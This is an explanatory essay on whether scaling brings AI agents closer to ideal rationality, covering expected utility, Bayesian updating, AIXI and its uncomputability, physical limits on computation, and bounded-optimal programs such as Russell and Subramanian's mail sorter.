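# Does scaling bring AI agents closer to ideal rationality, and what limits their performance?

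## What ideal rationality is and how to measure the distance from it

Ideal rationality is a standard for belief and choice. An ideally rational agent holds the beliefs that its evidence best supports and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, without counting the time or effort that thinking takes. Philosophers, mathematicians and economists developed the standard for human decision-makers, and AI researchers later adopted it to describe what an intelligent machine ought to do. An agent is anything that perceives an environment and acts on it. For example, Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes a software agent that takes in keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by displaying text, writing files and sending packets.

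Much of the recent progress in AI has come from scaling, which means building larger models and using more data and computation. Scaled-up systems score higher on most tests, but a system can improve for years and still fall far short of the best possible score. On some tasks, a system may stop improving because no better score exists. Hahn (2026), in *Human Rationality in Research*, treats the rationality of AI systems as an empirical question, while noting the intuition that machines are rational by definition because they calculate without emotion. On her account, researchers have to check whether the systems' behaviour fits the norms of logic, probability and decision theory. For any given task, that means finding out what the best possible performance is and why a particular system falls short of it.

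### Expected utility and Bayesian updating

The expected utility of an action is the value of each of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of that outcome and summed. For an action A with possible outcomes o,

EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

where U(o) is a number for how much the agent values the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 in any weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The order of the outcomes does not settle the matter alone. With utilities of 4, 2 and 8 the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now comes out ahead, at 4.4 against 4. Utilities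 therefore have to measure how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another.

The probabilities come from the agent's beliefs, and Bayes' rule governs how those beliefs should change with new evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

*Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* gives a small example. Suppose half the people in a crowd are women, and 80% of the women and 30% of the men have long hair. An observer who glimpses long hair should raise the probability that the person is a woman from 0.5 to 0.4 / 0.55, or about 0.73. The rule does not specify where the starting probability, called the prior, comes from.

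Rationality is always relative to a stated measure of success, and a bad measure leads to bad behaviour however well the agent reasons. Russell and Norvig imagine a cleaning robot scored by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift. The rational course for that robot is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back on it and clean it again.

### The axioms, and what it costs to break them

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known argument for using expected utility as the standard of rationality. It starts from preferences alone. They laid down four axioms for the preferences of an agent choosing among lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the axioms with a traveller who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam.

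- Completeness: she can compare any two options, so that for Amsterdam and Bangkok she either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: since she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.
- Continuity: some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle option, say a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam against Bangkok for certain.
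- Independence: since she prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, she also prefers a coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff to a coin flip between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 0.75, because the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Leonard Savage later extended the result to agents who must supply the probabilities themselves, and derived both their beliefs and their utilities from their preferences.

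An agent that breaks the axioms can end up paying for nothing. The standard demonstration is the money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the agent worse off. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, an academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays so much more. Because these preferences form a cycle, the dean can charge $20 for each swap to a preferred contract, and after three swaps the academic is back with the original offer and has lost $60.

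An academic who foresaw the whole sequence would avoid the loss by accepting the first swap and refusing the second, so Gustafsson rearranges the offers. Now the dean announces that the academic can pay at once to keep the full professorship, which ends the negotiation. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post in exchange, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take the assistant post at the last offer. She would therefore accept the associate post one step earlier, since she prefers it to the assistant post. But she prefers the full professorship to the associate post, even at a slightly higher cost, so she pays at the start. Her circular preferences lose her money despite her perfect foresight, since she could have kept the same contract for free by refusing every offer.

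The corresponding device for beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. In 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), someone pays $0.50 for a bet worth $1 if it rains and $0.60 for a bet worth $1 if it does not. The bets cost $1.10 together and return $1 either way. The person loses money because their probabilities for rain and no rain sum to 1.1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, any set of betting odds that violates the axioms of probability allows a Dutch book, and odds that obey them do not, at least for a finite number of bets. A parallel argument supports updating by Bayes' rule. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* points out that Dutch books constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The case for the von Neumann–Morgenstern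 axioms therefore has to rest on other arguments, such as money pumps.

All of this can be disputed. An agent can decline to bet, and many sensible people violate Independence in a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. They prefer $2,400 for certain to a draw from 100 tickets in which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But they also prefer a draw in which 33 of the 100 tickets pay $2,500 and the rest pay nothing to one in which 34 pay $2,400 and the rest pay nothing. The two choices differ only in what the other 66 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same on both options, so Independence rules out this combination of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts attitudes to risk among four main challenges to expected utility, along with infinite values, goods that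 can't be compared and imprecise probabilities, but still describes it as the prevailing theory. These disputes make little difference to what counts as best when a task has a fixed score, such as games won or outcomes correctly predicted. They matter more when researchers ask whether a model's choices are consistent with one another.

One objection to Dutch book arguments applies directly to machines. To be safe from a sure loss, an agent must give probability 1 to every logical truth, including truths so complicated that nobody has proved them. Full consistency can therefore take an enormous amount of computation.

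### Four levels of performance

A rational decision can turn out badly. Russell and Norvig describe a man who sees a friend across the Champs-Élysées, finds no traffic and starts to cross. A cargo door then falls off a passing airliner and crushes him. His decision was still rational, because rationality means maximizing expected performance given the evidence, and knowing the actual outcome in advance would have taken omniscience. But a lack of evidence doesn't excuse someone who fails to notice an approaching truck because they crossed a busy road without looking, since looking was an available action with a high expected value.

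A system's score can be compared with several benchmarks, and the choice matters. The highest is the clairvoyant benchmark, the score of an agent that knows in advance how everything will turn out. Next is the ideally rational agent, which has only the evidence available to the real system but can think without limit. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that no such agent exists outside trivial settings, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. A chess program that eventually finds the right move may take 10^50 times too long. The next level down is the bounded-optimal program, the best one that a given machine can run in a given environment, followed by the system that was actually built.

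A clairvoyant agent outperforms an ideally rational one because some outcomes are unpredictable, either through pure chance or because they depend on facts the rational agent has no way to learn. The ideally rational agent outperforms the best program the machine can run because the machine's computation is limited. This difference is the computation gap. The actual system falls short of that best program because its design or training is imperfect.

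The scheme sorts shortfalls by cause, and therefore by remedy. It makes no claim about how intelligence works. The levels can change. For example, an extra satellite gives a weather forecaster new evidence, which raises the ideal level. A faster computer raises the level that the best program can reach, so a system that stays the same falls further below it. On most practical tasks, nobody can calculate the two middle levels exactly, so researchers have to estimate or bound them.

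### A coin and an imitation coin

All four levels are easy to compute for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The clairvoyant guesses every toss correctly. An ideally rational agent that knows the bias always guesses heads and is right 70% of the time. This strategy takes very little computation, so the best program for even a tiny machine also scores 70%. A system that randomly guesses heads 70% of the time and tails 30% of the time is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of tosses. Psychologists call this strategy probability matching, and it is well documented in people. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the same calculation for two buttons with these odds.

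More generally, a system that guesses heads on a share q of tosses is right with probability 0.3 + 0.4q. Accuracy rises with q to a maximum of 70% at q = 1. A larger model can't exceed this, because independent tosses contain no further pattern to find. Better guessing can raise accuracy from 58% to 70%, but gaining any of the other 30 points requires new evidence, for example from a camera that films the coin in flight.

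A pseudo-random generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. If such a generator replaces the coin and prints heads 70% of the time, the seed determines every result. An agent with unlimited computation that knows the generator's design could run it from every possible seed and discard each seed whose output conflicts with the results so far. After enough results, it would predict all the rest. A 256-bit seed has about 10^77 possible values, too many for any real machine to check.

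| Level | Biased coin | Pseudo-random generator |
|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant | 100% | 100% |
| Ideally rational agent | 70% | 100%, after enough tosses to identify the seed |
| Best program for a limited machine | 70% | about 70% |
| System that matches probabilities | 58% | 58% |

Shortcuts do exist for weak generators. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the cryptographers' definition of a strong one. No algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the seed can tell the output from true randomness, except with an advantage that shrinks faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial. Equivalently, no such algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist, but nobody has proved it. The 70% in the table depends on that conjecture. It also assumes a fresh seed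 for each run, because if the seed were fixed, a program with that seed written into it would score 100%.

The coin and the generator look the same to an observer with limited computation, and in both cases a system's accuracy would rise to 70% and stay there. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that no observer could predict the outcomes better. Finzi and colleagues stress that randomness depends partly on how much computation the observer has.

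### What "scaling" means for language models

Most current AI agents run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network processes text in small pieces, called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of output that are rated highly by people or automatic checks. To make an agent, they put the model inside a program that carries out the commands in the model's output, such as searching the web or changing a file, adds the results to the text, and runs the model again until the task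 ends.

"Scaling" such a system can mean four things. Developers can give the model more parameters, train it on more data, or use more training computation, which rises with the number of parameters, the amount of data and the number of passes over the data. They can also increase test-time compute, the computation that a trained system uses on a single problem, for example for search or written reasoning. A larger model or longer reasoning amounts to a more powerful machine, which narrows the computation gap. Further training mostly brings a system closer to the best its machine could do. New data can do that too, but it can also supply missing facts, which raises the ideal level itself.

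Weak pseudo-random generators are a good place to see these effects apart. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to continue sequences from the family of generators that NumPy, a popular software library for numerical work, uses by default. Each generator keeps a hidden number s, which it updates by the rule

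s_new = (a × s_old + c) mod m

and it scrambles s before printing part of it. The test sequences used values of a and c that the networks had not met in training. In one simpler variant, without scrambling, Tao and Barkeshli let the network see a single bit of a 16-bit state at each step, so that the sequence resembled tosses of a fair coin. By the 256th bit the network predicted the next one with 95% accuracy. What looked like chance was a computation gap, and a small one.

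In the main experiments, larger networks needed 128 outputs to reach the accuracy that smaller ones reached after 256. More training data helped only up to about a million pairs of a and c, out of more than 500 million possible pairs. For m of 2^20 and above, networks stalled when they trained on the hard sequences directly. Networks of the same design learned the task within the same number of steps when they started from a model trained on a smaller m and were also given a few easier sequences during training. The stall therefore came from how the networks were trained, although training the starting model took extra computation.

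*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers can predict simpler generators, which print s without scrambling it, up to m = 2^32 when m stays fixed. For the scrambled kind, Tao and Barkeshli found that the number of outputs a network must see before it exceeds 90% accuracy grows as half the square root of m. The computation per prediction grew roughly as m^0.53, compared with m^2.5 for a brute-force search, so the networks had found a much more efficient method. But NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit state. If the same rule held at that size, far beyond the 22 bits of the largest experiment, a network would need about nine billion billion outputs to exceed 90% accuracy.

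## AIXI, an ideal agent that cannot be computed

An agent with unlimited computation could predict the pseudo-random generator because it knew the generator's design and only had to find the seed. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts without that kind of knowledge. It treats every possible program as a candidate explanation of its surroundings, discards the programs that conflict with its observations, and plans with the rest. No computer can run AIXI, but it defines an ideally rational agent precisely enough to prove theorems about it.

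### Every program as a hypothesis

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, divides the agent's life into cycles. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept eₖ, made up of an observation and a reward rₖ. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible by the last cycle, m.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the player should always guess one. If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, two heads is the better guess. A player who knows the probability of heads can find the best guess by maximizing expected utility. AIXI addresses the case where the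 agent doesn't know that probability, and may not even know that coins are involved.

AIXI's hypotheses are all the computable environments, meaning those that some program can simulate. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can execute any program. Before the first cycle, a program q of length ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program that is 10 bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Ray Solomonoff devised this weighting, called the Solomonoff prior, in the 1960s for predicting sequences.

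The prior is a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter illustrate the principle with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k predicts that 10 comes next. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it predicts 58. The polynomial takes more bits to write down, so the prior gives it less weight.

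Bayesian updating then removes every program whose output differs from the actual percepts and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. The same method handles chance. For example, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time corresponds to a family of programs that share a short routine and differ in the random bits that follow it. After many tosses, the remaining programs together give heads a probability close to 0.7.

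Solomonoff proved that this method learns from little data. The Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) of the true environment μ is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Over an infinite sequence, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to less than K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant. Hutter derived a similar bound for wrong guesses. Suppose the description of the 70% coin takes 100 bits, and ignore the constant. In a million tosses, a predictor that knows the bias makes about 300,000 wrong guesses, and the universal predictor makes at most about 9,200 more. The number of extra wrong guesses per toss shrinks to zero as the number of tosses grows.

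### Planning

For any sequence of actions, AIXI gives each possible sequence of percepts a weight ξ (the Greek letter xi):

ξ(e₁…eₘ given a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The sum runs over every program q that prints the percepts e₁ to eₘ when it receives the actions a₁ to aₘ. The agent then chooses

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ given a₁…aₘ)

Here Σ(eₖ) means a sum over every possible percept in cycle k, max(aₘ) means the highest value that any action in cycle m can achieve, and argmax(aₖ) picks the current action with the highest value. The bracketed term is the total reward from the present cycle to the end. The history before cycle k is fixed, so programs that conflict with it contribute nothing. Read from right to left, the formula finds the best last action for every possible history, then the best action one cycle earlier given that choice, and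 so on back to the present.

Because AIXI's formula adds up all future rewards, AIXI can choose an action that earns less now but more later. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent that rests at the bottom earns 1/32 in the first cycle and 1/64 in the second. An agent that climbs earns nothing in the first cycle and 1/4 in the second, when it slides down. A learner that looks only one cycle ahead stays at the bottom. AIXI would climb once it had worked out the rule. It also explores without being told to, because information that improves later choices raises the expected total reward.

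### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter turned the same ingredients into a measure of intelligence, which they describe informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π scores

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent expects in environment μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, has a very low Υ (upsilon), because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher.

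AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher average score over all computable environments with these weights. In a single environment, another agent may do better, even a foolish one. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it, so after twelve rounds any sensible player says "Yes". But the player can't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in the 13th round. Someone too foolish to have noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive, and a clairvoyant certainly would. AIXI has no access to the future, so its score belongs to the ideally rational level, below the clairvoyant benchmark.

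### Why no computer can run it

To calculate ξ exactly, a computer would have to determine which programs eventually print a given sequence of percepts. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, others run forever, and no algorithm can tell the two apart in every case (the halting problem). A computer can still approximate ξ from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one when it produces the right output. Hutter explains that the resulting guesses about the best action eventually settle on the right one, but that no one can ever be sure they have settled.

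Planning would be infeasible even if computing ξ took no time. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per cycle, looking 100 cycles ahead involves 4^100, or about 10^60, different futures.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable agents can come as close to the top score as one likes, although none reaches it. Their proof uses an agent that looks up AIXI's actions for the first k cycles in a stored table and then repeats some arbitrary action. The agent loses little if the rewards after cycle k count for little. Such a table exists for every k, but no program can generate the tables for all k, so the proof doesn't show how to build the agent.

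### AIXItl and the cost of one more bit

Hutter also designed a version, AIXItl, that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each program is a complete agent that outputs an action and a rating, which is its estimate of the future reward it will receive. AIXItl admits a program only if there is a mathematical proof that it never overestimates this reward.

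1. Before the first cycle, it generates every string of a chosen length, checks which strings are valid proofs of honest rating, and keeps the corresponding programs if they are short enough.
2. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far. A program that hasn't finished after t steps gets a rating of zero.
3. It takes the action with the highest rating, receives the next percept and repeats the second step.

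Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, proves that AIXItl's estimate of its own reward is at least as high as that of any program within set limits on length and computation time, provided a short enough proof shows that the program never overestimates its reward. So if such a program could match a human being, AIXItl could too.

The computation time per cycle is of the order of 2^l × t, because there are about 2^l programs to run. For l = 100, that means about 1.3 × 10^30 programs. Even if each took a single step, a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second, about the speed of today's largest supercomputers, would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. Yet 100 bits is only about the storage needed for a 12-letter word in a text file. Each additional bit doubles the time, so l = 110 would take about a thousand times longer than l = 100.

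The preparation takes even longer. Hutter points out that a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program, and the time needed to check all strings of n bits grows as n² × 2^n. Checking all strings of 1,000 bits would take around 10^307 steps. He also admits that some good programs may be unable to justify their actions in the required form, or may be honest but have no short proof of it. Another difficulty is that control can pass from one program to another between cycles, as if a new player had to take over a chess game in the middle of someone else's strategy.

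The theorem shows that AIXItl outperforms programs that use t steps per cycle, but AIXItl uses 2^l times as much computation as each of them, so it is not the best program for the computer it runs on.

### Limits on any physical machine

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed for some of this computation. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit releases at least kT × ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. If each of the 2^100 programs erased one bit, a single decision would use at least 3.6 billion joules, or about 1,000 kilowatt-hours, which is feasible. If each erased a billion bits, a one-gigawatt power station would have to run for about 115 years. At l = 200, even one erased bit per program would take the Sun's entire output for nearly 400,000 years. A computer that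 erased nothing could avoid this minimum in principle, but it would still have to run all the programs.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), names three other physical limits. The speed of light limits how fast signals can travel between the parts of a machine. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite space with finite energy can hold. The report examines how AI might develop beyond the human level. It defines "superintelligence" as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything, and argues that even such a system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Its full list includes non-physical limits and covers restrictions on a machine's computation, its evidence and its actions.

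| Kind of limit | Example | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Energy per erased bit, speed of light | Computation |
| Real time | A biological experiment takes as long as the organism takes | Evidence |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and material | Actions |
| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision | Evidence and control |
| Complexity theory | Exact solutions to some problems take too many steps | Computation |
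| Logic | The halting problem | Computation, even with unlimited time |

Faster computers don't make measurements more precise, and they speed up an experiment only if a simulation can replace it. Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell from the list whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. The limits from complexity theory often describe the worst case, and approximate methods often do well with far less computation.

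### Approaching the ideal from below

Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the upper end of a scale that real systems can keep moving up, since some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. They conclude that, with the right algorithms, intelligence in the Legg–Hutter sense increases continuously with computation and data. But they concede that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains. In AIXItl, for example, doubling the computation allows programs to be only one bit longer. The guarantee therefore supports scaling in principle, but gives little indication of how much any feasible increase in computation would achieve.

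Genewein and colleagues' argument about language models is more relevant to existing systems. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token. Better predictions allow shorter encodings of the text, so training amounts to a search for ways to compress it. A short program that prints a sequence is also a compressed form of it, and the Solomonoff prior favours short programs. They therefore describe pretraining as an approximation of universal prediction that uses limited resources and improves with scale. The AIXI recipe would turn the predictor into an agent by adding planning, including search at the time of use.

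In support, they cite Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), who examined whether a neural network can learn to do what Solomonoff's method does. The approach is to train a large network to predict sequences until it carries out something like Bayesian updating by itself. The network then doesn't have to list and test hypotheses for each new problem, because it did that work during training. According to Genewein and colleagues, this approach could in principle reach the universal limit.

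The argument holds only in principle, because it depends on having a network large enough to represent the right predictor and a training method that can find it. Training can fail to find the predictor even when the network is large enough, as happened with the networks that stalled on pseudo-random numbers. Genewein and colleagues call their arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and say that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long texts and robust planning.

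They add that AIXI is a method of learning, so it should not be compared with a language model that has already been trained. A fair comparison would either compare AIXI with the whole training procedure or give AIXI the model's training data first. A specialized system might still do better on a narrow set of tests, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the tests became broader.

### Does a maximum score rule out an intelligence explosion?

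An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level, usually because AI systems build better AI systems. The Legg–Hutter score has an upper limit, which seems to rule out such an explosion. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) examines this argument with two games. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, players would soon reach perfect play, and faster computers wouldn't improve their play further. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it takes so much computation that players in a chess world could only get closer to it.

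A change of scale can make the same progress look explosive. For a score I between 0 and 1, the rescaled score 1/(1 − I) is 10 when I is 0.9, 100 when I is 0.99 and 1,000 when I is 0.999, and it grows without limit as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a player who improves from 0.998 to 0.999 has become only slightly better.

Hutter still doesn't conclude that an explosion is impossible. Among agents close to the maximum, a tiny lead might decide which of them survives or holds power. There may also be a lot of room between humans and the maximum. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top but says he can't rule it out. The second point seems stronger, because an upper limit doesn't stop a system that starts far below it from improving a lot. The score can't show how close humans are to the maximum, because nobody can compute it for them.

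### Which prior?

Bayes' rule doesn't specify the starting probabilities, so AIXI sets them by program length. Program length depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the universal machine. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine adds at most a constant to the number of errors.

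Leike and Hutter showed that agents have no such protection. They built a "dogmatic prior" around an arbitrary computable policy, which could even be to do nothing. The prior gives about 99% of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but pays zero reward forever after the first deviation. The rest goes to the usual mixture of environments. If the highest possible reward is 1, a deviation has an expected value below 0.01, so AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. It never learns that deviating would go unpunished, because an agent that follows the policy sees the same percepts whether or not the punishment exists. In a task where the agent has to predict bits, such a prior could hold AIXI to a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random.

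An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, whereas a predictor is shown the correct answer whatever it guessed. A bad prior can therefore stop an agent from taking the actions whose results would correct that prior.

The score has the same problem, because it also depends on a choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI with a badly chosen prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score uses another machine, and that any computable policy scores close to the maximum under some machine. Hutter had earlier shown that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, but this is true of every policy, so it no longer distinguishes AIXI. For any rival to a policy, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival at the first point where they differ. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a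 relative theory, dependent on the choice of universal machine, although it may still serve as a gold standard.

Choosing a natural machine instead of a contrived one might avoid dogmatic priors, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One could require short translation programs to and from a reference machine, but then which machines count as natural would depend on the reference machine. The rigged machine can also seem fairly natural by this test. With a threshold of 0.01, it needs only seven extra bits to run the reference machine's programs, although translation in the other direction requires a longer program if the policy is complicated.

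Another remedy is to force the agent to explore. A variant called BayesExp eventually approaches the best achievable reward on average, whichever machine is chosen. But it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it may end up in a trap where the best achievable reward is very low. Genewein and colleagues suggest a practical remedy: training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Predictions then depend more on evidence and much less on the choice of machine, but only in situations that the data cover.

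### An agent outside its own world

Because AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI itself is not, no hypothesis can contain AIXI or another agent like it. If two AIXI agents played against each other, each agent's prior would exclude its opponent. The formula also places the agent outside the environment, as if its computer could never break or lose power. Hutter discusses a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. The robot has no time to learn from the experience, so he concludes that it needs some built-in ability to survive.

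According to Genewein and colleagues, Meulemans and colleagues (2025) addressed two omissions in the theory of AIXI. They extended it to agents that are part of the world they model, and used a class of environments that can include other universal agents. Genewein and colleagues still consider how to get from this mathematics to working neural networks an open problem.

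## The mail-sorting agent and other models of bounded rationality

AIXI plans as if thinking took no time. The economist Herbert Simon objected to the same assumption in economics in the 1950s. Real people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate, so they can't work out the ideal choice. Simon suggested that they satisfice instead, which means they take the first option they find that meets a preset standard. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer above $300,000.

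Satisficing describes a lot of real behaviour, but as Russell and Subramanian point out, it never became a general account of what a limited agent ought to do. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed one in 1971, in which the agent maximizes expected utility after taking into account the time and effort that deliberation requires. This leads to a regress, because an agent deciding how long to think about a chess move has to think about that question too, and it is often harder than choosing the move.

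### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by asking what the designer should build, not what the agent should think about. The designer has a machine M, a set of environments E with their probabilities, and a utility function. Each program l has a value V(l, M, E), the expected utility of running it on M, including the effects of any delay while it computes. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the machine has a higher value:

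l_opt = argmax(l) V(l, M, E)

The search covers only programs that M can run. An ideally rational agent maximizes the same value over every possible way of responding to evidence, including ways that no program could carry out in time.

A chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2^67,000,000 programs. Few of them play legal chess. At least one has the best expected score on that computer under tournament rules, but nobody knows which.

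### Sorting letters against the clock

Russell and Subramanian studied a simpler machine, an automated mail sorter, to find a bounded-optimal program and prove that it is one. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has several procedures for reading postcodes, and the slower ones are more accurate. When a signal indicates that the next letter is coming, the machine must sort the current one using the result of the most accurate procedure that has finished.

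In a worked example, procedure A takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, which for a mail sorter means that it is right 20% of the time. B takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If the machine runs A and then B, A finishes after 2 seconds and B after 7. The machine uses A's answer for 50% of letters, B's for 30%, and has no answer for the rest, so the sequence has a value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running B alone also yields 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. C alone yields only 0.21 because it usually doesn't finish before the next letter arrives.

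If the machine knew when each letter would arrive, it could pick the best procedure that fits, and its value would rise to 0.37. That part of the shortfall is due to missing information. Faster hardware raises the value too:

| Speed of the machine | Value of the best program |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 |
| 2 times faster | 0.46 |
| 4 times faster | 0.58 |
| 8 times faster | 0.64 |
| No delay at all | 0.70 |

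Each doubling of speed adds less to the score than the one before, and the score stays below 0.70 at any finite speed. The best program also depends on the machine's speed. At double speed, A followed by B scores about 0.38, while C alone scores 0.46. A designer who bought the faster machine but kept the old program would score higher than before, but would be further below the best available score.

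Russell and Subramanian prove what form the best program takes under three kinds of time pressure. With a known deadline, it runs only the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there is instead a fixed penalty for each second, it runs only the procedure with the highest accuracy minus total time penalty. With an unpredictable deadline, there is always an optimal sequence of procedures ordered from quick and rough to slow and accurate, and they give an algorithm that finds it.

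In a simulation, the sorter could choose from 40 neural networks. At about six letters per minute, the best sequence of networks earned roughly 7% more than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew when arrival times were less regular.

Another theorem covers procedures that the machine's designer obtains by training. If each trained procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and the designer's estimate of its accuracy is off by at most δ, then with high probability the program built from these procedures falls at most ε + 2δ below the bounded-optimal one. Better training therefore brings this system as close as one likes to the best its machine can do. The proof applies only to machines that run separate procedures in sequence, which are much simpler than a language model.

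### Why single decisions mislead

Suppose the next letter arrives after nine seconds. A machine that runs A and then B will send the current letter wherever B indicated, with a 50% chance of being right. C could have finished by then, and the postcode image contained all the evidence C needed. Judged on this letter alone, the machine acted on a poorly supported belief. But it runs the same program on every letter, and always running C would lower its overall score.

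Adding a check that spots such cases wouldn't necessarily help. If the check took one second per letter, A would finish after 3 seconds and B after 8, and the value would drop from 0.25 to 0.20. The check would help only if preventing mistakes added more value than the delay took away. A bounded-optimal agent can therefore make mistakes that are easy to spot, because avoiding them would slow it down elsewhere. Measuring how far an agent is from bounded optimality requires comparing whole programs, because grading its decisions one at a time measures its distance from ideal rationality instead.

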